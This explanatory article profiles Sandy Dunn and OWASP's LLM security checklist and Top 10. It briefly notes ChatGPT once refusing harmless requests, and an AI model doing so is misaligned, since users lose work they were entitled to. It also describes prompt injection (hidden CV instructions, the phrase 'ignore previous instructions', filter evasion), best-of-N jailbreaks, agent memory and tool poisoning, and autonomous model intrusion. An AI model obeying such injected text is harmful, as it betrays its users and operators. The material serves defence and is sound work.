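# Sandy Dunn on cybersecurity and governance checklists for LLM applications

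## Who is Sandy Dunn, and what is her part in OWASP's work on LLMs?

Sandy (Sandra) Dunn is a chief information security officer (CISO) who has taught cybersecurity at Boise State University. She proposed and led the LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist, a free guide for organisations that want to use software built on large language models. She wrote it with volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free software security guidance. Version 1.0 came out in February 2024.

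A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM application is the software around the model: the prompts its developers write, the data it draws on, the tools it can call and the screen the user sees. For example, a shop's support chatbot might connect a model rented from OpenAI to the shop's order records. The shop's security team then has to protect the records and the connections as well as the model's output.

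### A volunteer body

OWASP has long published ranked lists of security risks under the name "Top 10". Its Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, and the work around that list has since grown into the GenAI Security Project. OWASP (2026) describes the project as a global open-source community for the security of generative AI and of agents (LLM-based systems that take actions through tools). More than 30,000 people have joined the project on LinkedIn, and OWASP says hundreds contributed to the latest edition of the list.

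In ITSPmagazine's *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, Dunn stressed more than once to podcast host Sean Martin that OWASP is "not a standards body". A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements that a company may have to prove to an auditor or a customer it meets. OWASP cannot make anyone do anything, which Dunn considers a strength. OWASP's volunteers answer to no single company or country, so they can act as what she calls "connective tissue", referring readers to ISO, national laws or MITRE (a nonprofit that catalogues attackers' techniques) without competing with any of them.

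However, companies sponsor the GenAI Security Project, and some of them sell AI security products. In *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, the security firm Trend Micro announces its gold sponsorship. In ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, recorded about a year after the first interview, Dunn said that the Top 10 had "really become a standard". Vendors were showing customers how their products defended against each entry, and others were writing governance lists and tests based on it. Nobody has to follow the list, but a company buying AI security tools will probably come across it.

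### From printers to healthcare

Dunn started in computer sales. In Alice's *AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 interview, she recalls taking phone orders at Micron PC when a customer buying a laptop told her about Carnivore, a government system for intercepting network traffic, which fascinated her. Around 2001 HP hired her for competitive intelligence, the study of rivals' products, on its multifunction printers. Few people wanted to discuss security then, but she thought a company shipping such devices ought to care about it. She taught herself from podcasts and by trying out Nessus, a program that scans networks for weaknesses. She has joked that she is amazed HP did not fire her for some of what she did while learning.

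According to *Cybersecurity Vet Sandy Dunn Joins BreachQuest as CIO and CSO* (Martin, 2022), Dunn spent 15 years at HP, where her posts included information security officer and product security strategist. She then became CISO of Blue Cross of Idaho, a health insurer. In February 2022, BreachQuest, a startup that helped companies prepare for cyberattacks, announced her as its chief information officer and chief security officer.

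Dunn was working as a consultant by the time the checklist was released publicly. SC Media's short profile, *Sandy Dunn*, lists QuarkIQ LLC as her consulting company, and press coverage of version 1.0 in 2024 described her as QuarkIQ's CISO. In early 2025 she introduced herself as CISO of Brand Engagement Network. She was later CISO of SPLX, which sells automated AI red teaming, meaning tests that attack an AI system as an adversary would. The SC Media biography from her time at SPLX is undated, but it credits her with COMPASS, a 2025 OWASP method for ranking AI threats, so she held that job in 2025 or later. She now works at Knowtion Health, a healthcare company, and was its CISO when she spoke to Alice shortly before the Black Hat security conference of August 2026. Profiles from late 2023 onward also list her as an adjunct professor at Boise State.

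### How the checklist began

ChatGPT did not impress Dunn at first. Security vendors had been promising her artificial intelligence for years, and she had grown numb to the phrase. She took about 30 days to open an account. She changed her mind after using it, and told ITSPmagazine that she had never seen anything happen so quickly in her long career in computing.

She wanted to know what she should worry about, so she joined Slack and Discord channels where people were discussing the threats. One belonged to the new Top 10 group, led by Steve Wilson, who founded the list. For a long time she mostly listened, and she called herself a "lurker". As the group described more things that could go wrong, she kept asking, as a CISO would, what she should do about them that day.

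Her conversations elsewhere led her to the same conclusion. Some organisations were connecting LLMs to email and financial accounts before anyone understood the risks. Others had decided to block the tools, but Dunn thought they were probably failing because there were so many plugins and rival chatbots. She also thought blocking put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers could use any tool they liked. She took the idea of a checklist for CISOs to Wilson, who told her to set up a sub-project and start work. She gives him much of the credit for how the work went.

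Dunn began work on the checklist in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*. Draft 0.1, dated 1 November, was credited to her alone. The public draft, version 0.5, came out on 6 December as the *LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist* (2023) and was credited to her and the team. By her own count, she rewrote the text about five times, partly because the technology kept changing and partly because other members sent comments. Version 1.0, Dunn and her team's 32-page *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024), was released on 19 February 2024. Its revision history dates the preceding draft, 0.9, to 15 February 2023, months before the first draft existed; the year is evidently a slip for 2024. Version 1.1 is on a page that OWASP dates 7 May 2024 and has a third title, OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity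 and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024).

Dunn had the idea for the checklist and wrote the first draft, but a team produced the finished wording. Version 1.0 lists fifteen contributors, with Dunn first. The others include Wilson, John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, and Rob van der Veer, who leads OWASP's wider work on AI security and privacy. A copy of the later version that circulated in 2025, OWASP's *LLM AI Cybersecurity*, lists the same fifteen people.

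The team also changed the document's scope. Dunn's early draft covered a lot of law, mostly US state privacy statutes, and reviewers found it too centred on the United States. She tried adding India, China and Spain, but concluded that the subject was bigger than LLMs and fitted better in van der Veer's group, the OWASP AI Exchange. The published checklist therefore covers law only at a high level, as one of thirteen areas ranging from threat modelling to red teaming.

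### Her place on the Top 10 team

Wilson founded and led the Top 10. Dunn belongs to its core team, according to SC Media, and her own projects there are the checklist and COMPASS, which carry the list's name. She has also worked on OWASP's glossary, and for a while she helped Scott Clinton, who now chairs the GenAI Security Project, count the places that cited the list. In working groups she presses for tools that people can use in their jobs. There was already plenty of what she calls "puffy high-level guidance", and much less on how a security team could start.

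She has explained this work mainly on podcasts: twice on Martin's *Redefining CyberSecurity*, on *Business Security Weekly*, and in 2026 on Alice's *Curiouser & Curiouser*.

Members propose risks for the list, discuss them, and decide the contents by polls, and the group tries to resolve disagreements. Dunn calls the process "very democratic" and praises Wilson for hearing everyone without letting the debate turn theoretical. After version 1.1 appeared in October 2023, the team also surveyed outside practitioners for the next major revision. In an article that Malware News reposted, Wilson explained that he wanted to hear about emerging risks that "may not be showing up in our data".

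During work on the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, some members wanted more than ten entries. Dunn argued hard against it. She said ten is "consumable" because a security team can work through ten risks and decide which come first, whereas a list of twenty makes her want "to hide under my desk". She granted that an LLM application can go wrong in far more than ten ways, but said the list tells people where to begin. She offered no study to support this argument about how busy people read, though it fits what she had heard from CISOs who did not know where to start.

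Because of the limit, the team had to make room for new risks. By Dunn's account, it merged insecure plugin design into the entry on supply chains and model theft into the one on unbounded consumption, then added two entries. System prompt leakage covers attacks that extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern retrieval, in which an application stores documents as lists of numbers, finds the ones closest in meaning to a question and gives them to the model. Prompt injection, text that makes an LLM follow instructions its developer or user did not intend, stayed in first place, and Dunn regards it as a problem that no current design can fully solve.

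### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. It still has ten entries, listed below in the order used in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text makes the model follow instructions nobody intended it to follow |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application exposes confidential data |
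| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Weaknesses arrive with outside models, data or code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker tampers with training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up bills, stops the service or lets an attacker copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False but believable output shapes a decision or an action |
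| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | An attacker extracts instructions or other context meant to stay hidden |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in retrieval leak or corrupt what the model reads |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

The eighth entry was called system prompt leakage in the 2025 list and now has a broader name. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that it now covers any hidden context an application gives its model.

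The team also changed its ranking method. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this time the team checked the vote against records of actual incidents. OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". ReversingLabs, a security company that reported on the document, says the team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to read them, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. According to Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, *The hardest AI security problems...*, the incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking and the vote for three quarters.

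Incident counts and votes differed most on prompt injection, the top-ranked risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the records can't confirm it because the attacks in question are missing from them. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher by incidents than by votes. The two rankings agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure.

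The choice of weights matters a good deal because the list has only ten places. Ranking by incident counts alone would have removed the risk that practitioners had put first in every edition. Giving voting three-quarters of the weight kept it on the list. The list therefore remains mostly what Dunn described in 2025, a record of what experienced people think deserves attention first.

It is unclear whether Dunn contributed to this edition. Constantin names Wilson and Rock Lambros, a security consultant, as its leaders, and OWASP does not mention Dunn in its announcement or on the edition's download page. However, Lambros told ITSPmagazine that he threw himself into OWASP's AI projects after meeting Dunn at a Black Hat conference.

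## Why does Dunn say LLMs need a different kind of defence?

Dunn gives two technical reasons. An LLM receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data. An LLM can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so passing a test proves less than it would for ordinary software. She adds that attackers start with an advantage, because AI speeds up their work and gives them more to attack.

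### Commands and data in the same text

Dunn explains the first reason by comparing an LLM with a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers find an order by typing a surname. The website puts the surname into a command and sends it to the database. If the code inserts the customer's text unchanged, a customer can type a command instead of a name, perhaps one that deletes every order, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases.

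Parameterised queries prevent it. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for the surname, and the website sends the surname separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a name to look up, even if it reads like a command.

An LLM has no such gap. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. A developer can add an instruction to treat a document only as data, but that instruction is also part of the sequence, and text in the document may influence the model more.

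In her first interview with ITSPmagazine, Dunn gave the example of a New York City chatbot that answered questions about running a small business. A man asked it a business question and for a poem about a wizard, and it gave him both. Dunn called this "relatively harmless", although the city's taxpayers were paying to generate the poem. The city could forbid poems, but the next person might ask for a song or a short story. Her point was that people can misuse such a system in an "infinite number of ways", so its owner can't list them all in advance.

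Two years later, in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the same comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In David C's example, a recruiter asks an LLM to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, which the model may follow. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" stops only people who use that phrase. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists other ways past a filter, including splitting the instruction across a document, writing it in another language and hiding it in an image.

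### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Dunn separates two attacks that people often confuse. She describes prompt injection as an attack on the user, in which someone else slips instructions into the user's conversation with a model, telling it to ignore the user and send out their private information. A jailbreak is an attack on the system by the user, who tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, perhaps by claiming to need dangerous instructions for a play.

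OWASP's 2025 entry defines prompt injection differently, as any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and treats jailbreaking as one form of it. Injection is direct when it comes from the user's own prompt, and indirect when it comes from outside material such as a web page or a file. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, the 2026 edition classifies jailbreaking slightly more narrowly, as a type of direct injection.

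SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 definition was narrower and closely tied to jailbreaks. The change was partly a matter of emphasis, since OWASP's slides for version 1.1 (2023) already separated direct from indirect injection.

Some cases fit OWASP's definition better than Dunn's. The man who asked for a wizard poem got the chatbot to do something its developer never intended, but he didn't attack another user, and the poem didn't break a safety rule. OWASP also describes a customer who tells a support chatbot to search private records and send emails. This isn't an attack on the user either, because the customer is the attacker and the company is the victim. Injection can even happen by accident. In another of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who is unaware of it pastes the advert into an LLM.

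Dunn's version is still useful for working out who needs protecting and who can protect them. OWASP says developers can reduce prompt injection through their own instructions and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training. A company that rents its model can't retrain it to resist jailbreaks, but it can decide which emails the model reads and what the model can do after reading them.

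### What a passed test is worth

In her second interview with ITSPmagazine, Dunn said that with LLMs "a pass isn't necessarily a pass". An attack might fail the first time and work on the third or fifth attempt.

Suppose an attack works on 2% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. A tester who runs it once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 tries is:

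1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

So an attacker with 50 tries will probably succeed, though a single test would almost certainly have missed the problem. Even 50 tests would have a 36% chance of missing it. A tester would need to see the attack fail 149 times in a row to be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 2%, and that would cover only one attack, in one wording, on one version of the system. Dunn noted that fine-tuning a model or changing its data can make an attack work that used to fail.

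Real attackers may do better than this calculation suggests, since they can change their wording after each failure. Lambros, who joined her on that podcast, mentioned Anthropic's research on "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many versions of a prompt until one works. But repeated attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

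Dunn concluded that organisations need to accept a broader range of risk, because they can no longer check everything once and call the system secure. She granted that security was never quite that clear-cut for older software.

Her two reasons are separate problems, and randomness is not the main obstacle to prevention. Developers can often reduce it until a model gives nearly the same answer every time. That makes testing easier, but if the hidden line in the CV worked once, it would then work nearly every time. OWASP's 2025 entry partly conflates the two problems when it says that, given the randomness in how models work, it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

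### Is there a complete fix?

Dunn told ITSPmagazine in early 2025 that no defence would be foolproof until someone redesigned how LLMs work. She said developers can likewise reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, but can't get rid of them.

David C largely agrees. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark the parts of a prompt that are data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. According to Respan, the 2026 Top 10 entry on prompt injection also says there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

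David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than an attacker and can be tricked into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused LLM can do. For example, an LLM that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would.

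The best-known attempt to build such limits into an application is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose you ask an assistant to send meeting notes to your colleague Priya. CaMeL turns your request into a short program that finds the notes, looks up Priya's address and sends the email, and it writes this program before any untrusted data can influence it. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every action against a policy. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to someone else, that instruction can't add a step to the program. If an address from the notes ended up in the recipient field, the policy could block the email because of the address's origin.

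*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with ordinary sandboxing, which restricts what a whole program can reach. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send out secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each email separately. It also doesn't need to recognise the wording of an attack, so it should work better against new ones.

However, CaMeL has limits. It writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features make it hard to guarantee where information will flow. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security. CaMeL also doesn't suit some tasks. If you ask an assistant to do whatever your manager's latest email says, it can't finish the plan without reading the email. And CaMeL controls the model's actions but not its judgments, so a dishonest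 CV could still get a high score.

Dunn's claim therefore holds for the model itself. CaMeL can block many harmful actions without a new kind of LLM because it changes only the application around the model. OWASP's 2026 edition takes the same approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model can do and where its output can go. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* describes this as containing the damage instead of trying to build a model that "cannot be fooled".

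All of these limits have drawbacks. Dunn worried about adding so much "friction" that an application stops being useful, and recalled a period when ChatGPT refused harmless requests without explaining why. An assistant that can't act on a stranger's email is safer, but it can't book the meeting a new customer has asked for. How much usefulness to give up depends on the job. David C advises that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

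### Faster attackers and a wider target

When version 1.0 of the checklist came out, Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that AI brings "asymmetrical warfare". She meant that attackers have the advantage because organisations have so much to defend, and that AI tools would speed up attacks. She said this speed-up was already happening.

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, so speed alone doesn't favour either side. Dunn wants defenders to use them, and has compared banning AI on a security team to giving the team a pitchfork when its enemies have guns. She has suggested using LLMs for threat intelligence and for dull work that could be automated.

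The number of things to defend is a better reason to call the contest uneven. An attacker needs only one try to work, while the defender has to worry about every document, email and web page that the model might read. Mistakes by their tools also tend to hurt defenders more, because an attacker can usually just try again. Dunn once asked an LLM to remove duplicates from a glossary of about 70 terms, and it cut the list to ten because it counted similar terms as duplicates. A defender who relies on a tool like that may lose something important.

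Agents add to what can go wrong. Dunn later listed three threats to them:

- **Poisoned memory:** an attacker gets false information or an instruction into the notes that an agent keeps between sessions.
- **Poisoned tools:** an attacker tampers with a tool, or with the description an agent reads when deciding whether to use it.
- **Impersonation between agents:** an attacker's program poses as an agent that others trust.

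The first two extend the problem of mixed instructions and data, because an agent reads its notes and tool descriptions as text, like a prompt. Memory also makes an attack last longer. Respan points out that a single successful injection can affect every later session that reads the same notes. Impersonation is partly an older problem, and agents can check each other's identity much as other programs do, but those checks won't help if the trusted agent has been fooled.

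In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for these systems, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 people. Memory and context poisoning has its own entry in the list.

### Her 2025 forecasts

In 2025 Dunn predicted that the next 12 to 18 months would bring supply-chain attacks, attacks at machine speed, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) carried out autonomously by AI.

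The evidence is strongest for machine-speed attacks, at least for AI's ability to carry them out now. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

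The test was easier than a real attack in some ways because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that AI can break into a hardened but undefended network cheaply and without human help. It doesn't show how often criminals do this, or whether an alert security team would stop them.

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). The theft fits Dunn's forecasts less well. Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews, a form of social engineering, and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed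 risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is not an example of the autonomous social engineering she forecast, and that forecast remains open.

The theft doesn't show whether the supply-chain forecast was right either, because by Segal's account the tool was Binance's own. The Top 10 can't settle it, since a ranking doesn't show whether supply-chain attacks became more common. The theft does support Dunn's broader warning about the wider target, because Binance's AI tool gave the thieves one more thing to attack.

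### How different must the mindset be?

Dunn also told Infosecurity Magazine that protecting an organisation from generative AI would take a "completely different mindset". That is hard to reconcile with the checklist, which treats existing security practices as the best remedy. A copy of the OWASP document that circulated in 2025 lists in its contents a section on combining LLM security with "Existing, Established Practices and Controls". SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which introduces another interview with Dunn, explains that much of the Top 10 looks familiar because LLMs are still software.

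Dunn has herself argued for ordinary security. She told ITSPmagazine that organisations should not protect AI separately from the rest of their technology. Before ChatGPT, she said, machine-learning teams often worked apart from security staff, and many of their systems' weaknesses were familiar, such as poor checks on who could log in and what they could do. She also thought these teams worried too much about theoretical attacks and too little about criminals who want money. She saw bringing in an LLM as a chance to fix such problems across the whole organisation.

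"Completely different" is therefore too strong for most of the work. Checking suppliers, restricting access and keeping logs matter at least as much for an LLM application as for any other. But a security team can no longer rely on cleaning the input, because no filter can reliably separate instructions from data, or treat one passed test as lasting proof that the system is safe. Access controls therefore matter more, since they still work after an attacker has manipulated the model.

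## What does the checklist tell an organisation to do?

An organisation following the checklist first decides how it wants to use LLMs, then works through thirteen areas covering attackers, staff, contracts, law and testing. Most of the items are ordinary management tasks, such as listing the AI tools in use or reading a supplier's licence.

### Neither rushing nor banning

Dunn wanted to help CISOs find a middle course between connecting LLMs to everything and banning them. She objected to rushing because an LLM can make existing disorder worse. She told ITSPmagazine that putting one into an unprepared organisation is like throwing dynamite into a dysfunctional bike factory and hoping for efficiency. For example, if a company connects a chatbot to its shared folders without ever having checked who can open them, any employee might find the payroll file by asking about salaries. Dunn also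 saw people using LLMs for problems that other software, or the existing way of working, might handle better or more cheaply.

Dunn opposed bans because they are hard to enforce and deny defenders tools that attackers have. A ban on chatbots also overlooks AI that the company already runs. Her example was Workday, staff-management software with AI built in.

In version 1.0, Dunn and her team added a passage on the threat of not using LLMs. It lists dangers such as losing ground to competitors, looking outdated to customers and making more human errors. A board should consider these points, but the checklist offers no way to weigh them against risks such as a leak of customer records. The passage may also encourage the rush that Dunn was trying to prevent. In *CISO Perspective*, a review of the checklist, Hughes (2024) warned that companies easily get caught up in hype and feel they must join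 the race, even without a sound business case.

### Choosing a way to deploy

OWASP addresses the checklist to executives, to leaders in technology, security, privacy, compliance and law, and to the teams that build and defend software. No department could complete it alone, because it requires skills as different as judging an insurance policy and setting up access controls.

Readers choose a strategy before they reach the thirteen areas. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the preparatory steps include reviewing the organisation's resilience to attacks and its security training, and talking to its leaders about AI. The organisation then compares five ways to deploy an LLM, ranging from public consumer apps to models trained on its own private data. Hughes names three types within that range:

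- Public API access, in which the organisation's software sends prompts to a provider's model over the internet.
- A licensed model, which the organisation uses under an agreement with its supplier.
- A custom model, which the organisation develops for its own purposes.

How an organisation should deploy a model depends on how sensitive the task is, what the model must be able to do and what the organisation can afford. Options that give more control are generally less convenient. A company that uses a public API mostly has to decide what data to send and on what terms. One that trains its own model must also protect the training data, the training process and the finished model.

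### Attackers and competitors

The first area, adversarial risk, covers competitors as well as attackers. A company should study how its rivals are investing in AI, and add AI-related incidents to its plans for responding to attacks. It should also recheck controls that AI may have weakened. For example, some companies let callers reset a password once software recognises their voice, and a cloned voice might now pass that check.

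Threat modelling, the second area, means working out systematically how someone could attack a system and what would stop them. The checklist has seven questions for this, including whether the business can prevent misuse by authorised users, protect the connections between an LLM and its databases, and "detect and neutralize" malicious inputs. Businesses can't reliably do this for prompt injection, so a team that simply ticks the box for malicious inputs has probably misunderstood the problem.

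Chris Romeo, co-founder of the threat-modelling company Devici, told ReversingLabs that blunt questions are too easy to skip. He prefers to describe a threat as a story, in which an attacker uses generative AI to personalise a phishing email and an employee becomes more likely to click its link. A team can then ask what might have interrupted the attack at each step.

### Finding the AI already in use

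The checklist describes shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, as the most pressing threat for many organisations that does not come from attackers. Employees may use unapproved websites or install unsafe browser plugins. A supplier may also add LLM features to an approved product through an update. A ban on chatbots does not prevent this, because employees are still using an approved program.

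The third area is an inventory of AI tools, which records each AI service, its owner, the data it uses and how sensitive that data is. The organisation also adds AI to its software bill of materials, the list of components in an application. New tools go through an onboarding process, and Hughes recommends a process for removing old ones.

An inventory will miss tools that people hide. Hughes argues that employees will keep using AI in secret if they fear punishment for admitting it. The checklist's fourth area, training, partly addresses this. Dunn's December 2023 draft had three training items, on legal and ethical issues, new threats such as cloned voices, and the skills of the teams deploying AI. Version 1.0 added two more, which advise managers to discuss planned LLM projects with employees and to be open about how the organisation uses AI, including in managing staff.

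### Who answers for AI?

Dunn says she starts with the business case, but it comes fifth in the checklist. The business case area consists of six possible benefits, each with a tick box. A company has to turn a benefit such as "Better operational efficiency" into a task before anyone can tick it off, perhaps by measuring how long staff now take to answer a question and setting a target for the LLM.

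The sixth area, governance, is largely about naming who is responsible for what. The organisation draws up a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. The checklist calls for named owners so that the organisation can act quickly. For example, if a shop's chatbot starts quoting false prices on a Saturday night, someone needs to know that they have the authority to turn it off.

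The organisation also sets rules for its data. The strictest is that a model should use only data that its least privileged user may see. If managers and temporary staff share an assistant, it shouldn't draw on salary records, even when a manager is asking. The rule is crude, since software can instead select documents according to who is asking, but it means nobody has to rely on the model to withhold information from some users.

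Employees need a simpler version of these rules. The checklist recommends publishing an acceptable-use matrix, a table of the generative AI tools they may use and what they may use them for. It provides no template, but a health insurer's matrix might look like this:

| Tool | Public information | Internal documents | Members' health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a personal account | Yes | No | No |
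| Assistant licensed by the company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approved claims tool | Yes | Yes | Claims staff only |

Unlike a ban, this tells an employee with an internal report to summarise which tool to open.

### Contracts, copyright and hiring

The legal area has fourteen items, several of which concern who pays when something goes wrong. A company should read the licence for each AI tool, because licences differ on how the supplier handles prompts, who owns the output and how the company may use it. A tool could be unsuitable for confidential work if its licence lets the supplier keep prompts. The company should also revise its agreements with customers to limit its liability for plagiarism, bias or infringement in AI output.

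An indemnity clause makes one party cover another's losses. The checklist recommends establishing how to determine whether the AI's provider or its user caused a harmful event. That could be hard with an LLM. If a customer tricks a chatbot into revealing someone's records, the customer is to blame, but the model's developer and the company that gave it access to the records may be too. The checklist also warns that general liability and directors and officers insurance probably won't fully cover AI use.

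The checklist states that copyright requires a human author, without naming a country. If a chatbot writes part of a company's software, the company may be unable to stop a rival from copying that part. The output may also infringe someone else's rights. The checklist therefore recommends restricting or prohibiting generative AI where the company needs enforceable rights, though it does not support a general ban on LLMs.

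Hiring tools can lead to two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it harms one group more than others. For example, a tool that marks down gaps in employment might reject more women than men, even without data on applicants' sex. An employer should ask the vendor how it trained the model, how it monitors and corrects bias, what accommodations it offers applicants and when it deletes their data.

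### Starting from existing law

When version 1.0 came out, few AI laws were enforceable. Dunn advised companies to start from laws that already applied, such as US state privacy laws and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's rules on collecting and securing personal data, and on fairness and accuracy, don't depend on the technology, so they still apply when a company puts European customers' records into a prompt. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that many state laws likewise don't mention AI but could still affect its use.

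Although the team cut most of Dunn's US legal material as too centred on one country, the regulatory area is still mostly American. It cites state rules, such as Vermont's on monitoring employees and Illinois's on consent to facial recognition. Version 1.0 names more states than the December draft, and OWASP added a short passage on Canada in version 1.1.

The same area says that the EU AI Act will apply "in 2025 at the earliest". That was correct, but a company now needs more detail. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

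| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes; deadline for some existing systems to meet a transparency rule on synthetic content |
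| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Some of these dates changed recently. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the law postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which include employment, from August 2026. The law also softened the literacy duty, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level.

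These changes support Dunn's advice. The deadline for a company preparing a hiring tool for the high-risk rules moved by sixteen months, while the GDPR applied throughout.

### Building and testing

The ninth area covers building or buying an LLM application. Its items include least privilege (giving a person or program only the access needed for its task), checking inputs and outputs, and keeping secure logs. A company should ask its suppliers for outside audits, code reviews and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, and keep asking after signing the contract. It should also rehearse its response to an LLM incident.

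Testing should also continue after release. The tenth area follows the US standards agency NIST, which recommends testing, evaluation, verification and validation throughout a system's life. The checklist says executives should get regular reports on the model's security and reliability, but it doesn't specify what results would be good enough.

The eleventh area covers model cards, in which developers describe a model's design, training data, performance and limitations. Risk cards describe possible harms, such as bias or loss of privacy. An organisation should keep track of the cards for every model it deploys, including those it uses through another company. Cards help a buyer ask better questions, but they aren't independent evidence because the developer writes them.

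Retrieval, the twelfth area, has the least useful advice. The text explains how retrieval works, but its only two tick boxes are links to articles. A company has to work out for itself how the general advice on access control applies, including who may add documents and which users may see them.

The thirteenth area has one item, which is to make red teaming standard practice. The checklist warns that red teaming can't catch every harm and should be used with other tests and external audits. Hughes adds that a company should find out what its supplier permits before attacking the supplier's system.

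### A health insurer's chatbot

Suppose a US health insurer wants a chatbot to answer its members' questions. Under the checklist, each organisation fills in its own RACI chart, so the roles in this example are only one possibility.

The head of customer service is responsible for the business case. Members mostly ask what their plan covers and whether the insurer has paid a claim. Ordinary software can look up a claim more cheaply than an LLM and without the risk of a made-up answer. An LLM could help with questions about coverage, because plan documents are long and members phrase their questions in many ways. The insurer therefore decides to use an LLM to explain plans and an ordinary web page to show claims.

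The general counsel is responsible for reviewing the supplier's terms. The terms for the cheapest public API let the supplier keep prompts, and members will type in their diagnoses whether or not the chatbot asks for them. Privacy law already protects much of that information. The counsel rejects those terms, and the insurer chooses a licensed model with stricter terms.

The privacy officer then applies the rule about the least privileged user. Anyone can open the insurer's website, so that user could be any member of the public, and the chatbot may draw only on public plan documents. Answering questions about a member's own records will require a separate version behind a login.

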